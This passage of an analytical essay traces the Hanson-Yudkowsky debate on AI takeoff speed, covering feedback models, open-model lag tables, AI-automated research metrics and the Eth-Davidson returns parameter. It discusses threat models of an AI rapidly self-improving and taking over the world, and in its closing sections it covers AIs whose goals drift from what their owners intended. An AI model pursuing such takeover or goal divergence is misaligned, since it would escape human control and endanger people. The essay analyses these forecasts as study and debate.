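The equation also doesn't specify the unit of time. Growth to 22,000 times the starting level is a catastrophe if t = 10 means ten hours, but could be manageable if it means ten decades. Yudkowsky argued for expecting one of the extremes because a 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century, which he thought was a narrow range among all the speeds at which an AI might improve. This argument is persuasive if computing speed determines how fast the AI improves. If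 the AI must also wait for experiments, new chip factories or human approval, its progress is tied to human timescales for as long as the wait lasts.

The premise about technology also has a problem. In a postscript to *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky took back part of the claim that human knowledge grows exponentially. He doubted that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all earlier history, though he could believe that it had produced more goods. But ten days earlier he had warned Hanson not to infer the speed of a search from the quantity of goods. Without a separate measure of knowledge, he could not say what curve of knowledge growth constant human brains had produced, so he could not say what curve to feed back into itself.

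### Hanson's objections

Hanson answered the prediction in *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans* (4 December), named after the sales forecasts of internet start-ups, which stay flat and then shoot upward. He imagined a firm that tries many models of future demand and finds that demand grows either very slowly or very fast in nearly all of them. The firm concludes that it is a good investment, because even a small chance of fast growth is worth billions. But very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, however many models allow for such returns.

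Hanson also denied that feedback was new. A larger population has more inventors, whose inventions can feed a larger population. Cheaper transport widens markets, which then support more specialized transport. Dozens of such loops running at once had usually produced the steady growth within his modes. Yudkowsky replied that in recursion the final product changes the design of the optimizer near the start of the chain. He granted that most AIs would never take off, but argued that some hockey-stick forecasts come true, as they had for Microsoft and Google.

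In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (5 December), Yudkowsky tried to distinguish weak loops from strong ones. A man who earns $100,000 a year and buys one bond that pays $500 a year has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but only once. Yudkowsky thought chip design was also a weak loop. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, chips would double in speed every nineteen months instead of every eighteen. He then imagined that the engineers were simulated minds running on their own chips, and that the rest of the economy ran on those chips too. The first doubling would take eighteen months, the next nine, then four and a half. The infinite series of doublings would be over in three years, unless the chips reached a physical limit first.

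Yudkowsky called this scenario unrealistic and meant it only to show the effect of a strong feedback loop. Hanson asked how to distinguish a "tremendous" influence from a "fractional" one, and later noted that Jed Harris, a chip expert, seemed to disagree that chip designers depended so little on recent chips. By then they were disagreeing about how strong the feedback would be, which neither had measured.

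Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's method, arguing that anyone can invent a theory for a remote subject. In *Test Near, Apply Far* (3 December), he wrote that a physicist who explains the voids between distant galaxies with a new kind of matter should first look for that matter, or try to make it, close to home. Yudkowsky asked how an observer before the first humans could have predicted them from concepts that had already passed such tests. Hanson granted that some observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent prediction.

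Yudkowsky went further in *Underconstrained Abstractions* (4 December), arguing that a theory can fit familiar data without the data supporting it. One model in growth economics assumes that people make new ideas by combining old ones. A hundred ideas taken three at a time give 161,700 combinations, far more than anyone can explore. The rest of the model uses only the fact that there are more ideas than people can explore, so any other explanation for that surplus would fit equally well. He made the same complaint about Moore's law, since the record fit both the theory that chips improved with time and the theory that they improved with the amount of thinking researchers had done.

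Hanson had a growth model for an economy with machine workers. Yudkowsky objected that it left out minds faster than human ones. Hanson answered that the simplest models use a single quantity of labour, which covers the number of workers, their hours and their speed. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because a hundred times as many researchers would not do what the original group could do in a hundred times as many years. He was right that familiar models can omit what matters most in a new case. But this does not make the alternative reliable, and his own concepts still had no track record.

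Even a very fast takeoff would not necessarily put one AI in charge. Hanson argued that humans pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not copy an improvement in the human brain, whereas the first farmers and industrialists had neighbours who could learn from them. He asked why AIs would not learn from one another in the same way.

Yudkowsky replied in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (3 December) that the AI programs of the day had incompatible designs. Programmers could buy a database of chess games but not what another program had learned from it, and they found it easier to let each program learn from scratch. He argued that AIs would have to understand AI theory before they could trade improvements to their code, and he expected a takeoff to have begun by then. Hanson answered in *Shared AI Wins* (6 December) that new technologies usually appear in many incompatible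 styles and then settle on common standards, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share their improvements.

Shared standards would make it less likely that one AI gets far ahead of the others, but they would help people less. As Yudkowsky pointed out, people cannot install a better memory algorithm, and AIs might gain little by explaining their discoveries to someone who thinks far more slowly.

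In *What Core Argument?* (10 December), Hanson estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, about sixty doublings, to take over the world within a week. Yudkowsky thought this too high. He expected programmers to spend some years bringing the AI to a critical point. It would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it developed nanotechnology, the ability to build machines molecule by molecule.

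Yudkowsky thought an AI could pass the human level just by correcting the faults of human minds. He saw room for at least a thousandfold speed-up in the thinking part of research, because scientists devote so little of their thought to key insights and so much to false leads and pet theories. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. This is a good objection, because the flaws are evidence that better minds are possible, but not of how much work each improvement would take, and the speed of a takeoff depends on that work.

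### What evolution was selecting for

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later took up Hanson's side of the debate. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) made a new argument against the comparison with chimpanzees. He argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution selected them for having offspring, not for technological skill, and an ability can change abruptly when it is only a by-product of what selection favours. AI developers will select for usefulness all along, so Christiano expected usefulness to rise much more smoothly.

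Yudkowsky (2021) conceded that the curve should look somewhat different when designers aim at general ability. But he argued that a small change in design can bring a great many abilities at once, whatever the designer was aiming at. Evolution produced human brains by adding fairly few genes to an ape, and brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals turned out to be general enough for nuclear engineering. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was treating smooth progress as the default without showing why the underlying technology would behave that way.

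In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo (2020) found some merit in both sides. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make animals much better at building up culture. If so, evolution may have missed an easy route that a developer would have taken. But he gave only a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their AIs. If they overlook one for years while computers improve, its discovery could cause a jump in AI capabilities.

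Ngo also described how culture could take off abruptly even under steady selection. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten people on average before someone gets it wrong, compared with about twenty at 95%. A small gain in accuracy can therefore double the time a group has to build on a skill. A commenter objected that the number of skills a species can teach may still grow gradually, even if this holds for any one skill, because some skills are much easier to copy than others. Ngo agreed that the argument was not conclusive, and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

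## Tests against later AI progress (2011 to December 2026)

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question again in person in June 2011. Two years later, Yudkowsky restated his case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a long paper on what a mind gains when it invests its thinking in becoming smarter. He sorted the possible futures by k, the multiplication factor from his 2008 argument:

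- If k is below 1, self-improvement dies out and life goes on much as before.
- If k is slightly above 1, AIs gradually take over the world's mental work, and growth speeds up at a pace that gives people some chance to react. Yudkowsky placed Hanson's forecast here.
- If k is far above 1, and an AI can improve itself without waiting for new chip factories, the result is a hard takeoff.

### Evidence on the returns to thinking

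The paper's dozen observations about these returns point in different directions. A chess program needs exponentially more computing power to raise its rating steadily, which suggests steeply diminishing returns. But better algorithms can replace a lot of hardware. Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was rated around 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. In science, the number of papers doubles about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

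He also compared natural selection with human engineers. A mutation that gives a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a sexual population of 100,000, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. Yudkowsky wrote that a graph of the order created per unit of time would therefore jump twice, when life began and when the human mind, a fundamentally different optimizer, appeared. He did not plot this graph, which is close to the one he had wanted in 2008.

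Yudkowsky argued that since all the observations are true, they must describe returns on different kinds of investment, and a good causal model should fit them all. He did not extend any one of these curves to AI.

This partly met Hanson's demand for data. Yudkowsky also conceded much of the difficulty he had raised in "Observing Optimization", writing that how narrow a target a search can hit "does not correspond very directly to most historical observables". He suggested reasoning about more directly observable kinds of growth. But the paper has no fitted model. Yudkowsky proposed that researchers write down rival models and check them against history to rule some out, and he left most of that work to others.

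The paper also gives a better argument for distrusting trends than the weak inside view of 2008. The economist Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976 that a relation between two quantities can break down when policy changes. American unemployment had tended to fall when inflation rose, but economists had seen this pattern while the central bank was holding inflation in check. When the bank let prices rise faster, hoping to create jobs, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the pattern broke down. Yudkowsky thought Moore's law depended on human engineers in a similar way.

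Yudkowsky had an imaginary critic raise a version of Hanson's complaint. The critic objected to bringing in "knowledge" and "difficulty", which nobody measures, when anyone can count the transistors on a chip. Yudkowsky replied with his 2008 example of minds that run a million times faster than ours. They would live through the years from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in about 21 hours, so it would be strange to expect them to take the usual eighteen months over the next generation of chips. This is hard to deny, but like the weak inside view, it shows only that chips would improve faster than the trend, not how much faster.

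Hanson was not persuaded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the argument. In *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), he responded that "intelligence" is a name for ability averaged over many separate tasks. He saw little reason to expect one project to find an innovation that improved nearly all of them at once.

### What Yudkowsky ruled out

Yudkowsky's December 2008 post *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* gave his critics claims that were easier to check. It lists several paths that he thought AI might take and several that he did not expect it to take.

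Yudkowsky's view allowed for an AI that does many tasks well but cannot redesign itself, and that its programmers improve smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him "to some degree". He ruled out the same AI continuing smoothly to the level of a very smart human, and then somewhat beyond, without ever understanding its own workings or setting off an intelligence explosion.

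Progress since then has looked much like the path he thought unlikely. Large teams of people have built each new model, mostly by using more computing power, more data and better training methods. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. The best score on this index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer. Models without this kind of reasoning gained 6 points a year.

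It is harder to say whether AI has also taken the path he ruled out. Models beat people on a growing list of benchmarks but do some office work worse than an ordinary employee, so they cannot be placed at a single point on a scale from average to very smart. They have also begun to do AI research, so it is no longer clear that they lack insight into their own workings. The index cannot answer the question, because a one-point gain does not correspond to a fixed gain in ability. A straight line on it could represent slowing, steady or accelerating gains in what AI can do.

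Yudkowsky also ruled out a self-modifying AI that improves from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. No AI has yet reached that level mainly by improving itself, so this prediction remains untested.

The last path Yudkowsky ruled out was the one he thought Hanson expected, though he said he might be misrepresenting Hanson's view. In it, a large and varied population of AIs has human-level skills, but each AI has them only in the fields it was trained in. The AIs trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy grows together. One of Yudkowsky's two objections was that human abilities share so much machinery that an AI able to do biology research could also learn many other jobs. He compared an AI with human-like skill in just one field to a global economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers.

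He was largely right about this. The leading systems of 2026 are general models that can each write software, translate and answer medical questions. Even for particular jobs, companies start with a general model and adapt it.

His other objection, that incompatible designs would keep AIs from exchanging what they had learned, has held up less well. Today a developer can download the weights of a large model, the numbers that store what it learned in training, and build a product on them. Weights from one design still don't fit into another, as he expected, but developers can train one model on another's text answers even when their designs differ.

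### How quickly rivals catch up

Trade of this kind bears on whether a takeoff would be local. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones that the public can use. He compared each downloadable model with the first closed model to reach its benchmark score.

| Downloadable model | Days behind when released |
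|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best downloadable model, and it was 93 days behind. Epoch AI found a similar average lag of four months for the period since January 2026.

These gaps favour Hanson, who expected improvements to spread. However, they are measured between published models, and as Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A rival can also catch up by finding its own methods, without anything leaking. And a three-month lead matters little when progress takes years, but it could be decisive in a takeoff that lasts weeks, which is the case Yudkowsky was arguing about.

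The most careful attempt to score the whole debate is a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, who looked for smaller predictions that later events could test and left aside the explosion, which had not happened. Yudkowsky did better on Lenat's Cyc project, which Hanson had defended and which did not lead to general AI, while Hanson did better on the importance of large amounts of content relative to clever design. 1a3orn concluded that Hanson probably did slightly better overall, though a reader who weighted the topics differently could call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson.

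Yudkowsky later remarked that deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, had generalized faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. On this view, events went further in his direction than he had claimed, because fairly simple methods produced broad abilities without any self-improvement. This counts against Hanson's expectation of many specialized tools. It also somewhat weakens Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast, in which most of the progress was supposed to come from recursive self-improvement.

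### AI that does AI research

In 2008, neither man could measure how strongly AI would feed back into AI research. Some companies now publish figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose what to work on, and more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

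A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. It estimates that agents working without help completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

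Doubling the success rate in seven months is a large improvement in the agents, but it is weaker evidence about the speed of discovery, just as a count of wolves is weak evidence about the speed of evolution. OpenAI warned that it is uncertain how the amount of code its researchers write relates to research progress. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown. As agents take over some tasks, the remaining ones limit the overall speed. If agents did half of the work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast.

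METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the speed of progress more directly. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone had sped up progress about 1.7 times (2 to the power 0.8). The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end.

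Even the central estimate led Lifland and colleagues to change their forecasts sharply. Assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much, they now expect AI to become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. Before the update, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of this level of AI arriving before 2029.

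In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that forecasts like this rely too much on benchmarks. One common measure is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes 80% of the time. Extending the benchmark trend gives 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure for real research tasks inside OpenAI and 177 times the figure for Google, which puts the real figures at roughly twelve and nine minutes. The 80% standard makes the gap larger, because researchers sometimes hand over tasks that nobody could complete, and a modest share of these would keep even a very capable agent below 80%. Naam also complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report, so outsiders cannot check the estimate that moved many forecasts.

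Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. The previous February, AI had failed every task that one of Epoch's researchers gave it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including two newer ones, and none met the standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index.

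These weaknesses matter for the feedback loop because choosing good ideas is the part of research that Yudkowsky expected an improved mind to speed up most. For now, AI seems to be adding a great deal of labour and much less judgement, but that could change quickly. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, who had argued against Yudkowsky that progress would be smooth, now expects very rapid progress very soon. He thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. This is compatible with his earlier view, since smooth progress can also be fast.

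### Can the loop sustain itself?

A speed-up of 1.7 times could be the start of an explosion or a one-off gain, depending on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson addressed this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), asking what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the supply of chips stayed the same.

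Their main parameter, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Efficiency here means how much an AI can do with a given amount of computing power. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, cumulative effort must quadruple for efficiency to double.

Suppose that software efficiency A equals total effort C to the power r, and that AI researchers supply effort in proportion to A. A little algebra then gives

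dA/dt = r A^(2 − 1/r)

Apart from a constant factor, this is the feedback equation from Yudkowsky's argument, with the exponent p = 2 − 1/r. Progress accelerates in percentage terms only if r is above 1.

| r | Exponent p | Time for each doubling of efficiency, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | twice as long |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 19% longer |
| 1 | 1 | the same |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 11% shorter |
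| 2 | 1.5 | 29% shorter |

Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing past improvements in the efficiency of AI software, in areas such as image recognition and language models, with the growth in research effort over the same years. They concluded that r could well be above 1, enough for feedback to overcome diminishing returns. But the estimates for different areas of software fall on both sides of 1, and this close to the threshold a small error could change the conclusion. Past researchers also gained computing power for experiments almost every year, so the historical figure may be too high for predicting progress by AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips.

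This is much nearer to what Hanson wanted in 2008 than anything Yudkowsky offered at the time, because it has a definite parameter, a threshold and data from ordinary research. It also weakens the claim that a soft takeoff needs exactly the right law of diminishing returns. At r = 0.8 progress slows gently, and at r = 1.2 the doublings get shorter only gradually. Even then, the whole series of doublings would take about nine times as long as the first, if nothing stopped it sooner. If the first doubling took six months, people would have years to respond.

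### Where the two men stand

Hanson still thinks a sudden local takeoff is very unlikely. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) lists the conditions that would have to occur together. An AI would need to find a far better way to improve itself than anyone else had, and the method would have to work across a huge range of tasks. Its owners would have to miss this, and its goals would have to change from serving them to something destructive. He thought it more reasonable to expect many competing AIs, whose owners test them often and drop those that misbehave.

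Yudkowsky has become more certain of disaster. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt. They don't say when such an AI will arrive because they think the outcome is easier to predict than the date.

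The book still draws on evolution, but mainly for an argument about goals. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet it produced people who use contraception and eat calorie-free sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will likewise produce AIs whose wants differ from what their makers intended. The argument does not depend on how fast evolution or human thought found new designs, so Hanson's growth modes are not evidence against it.
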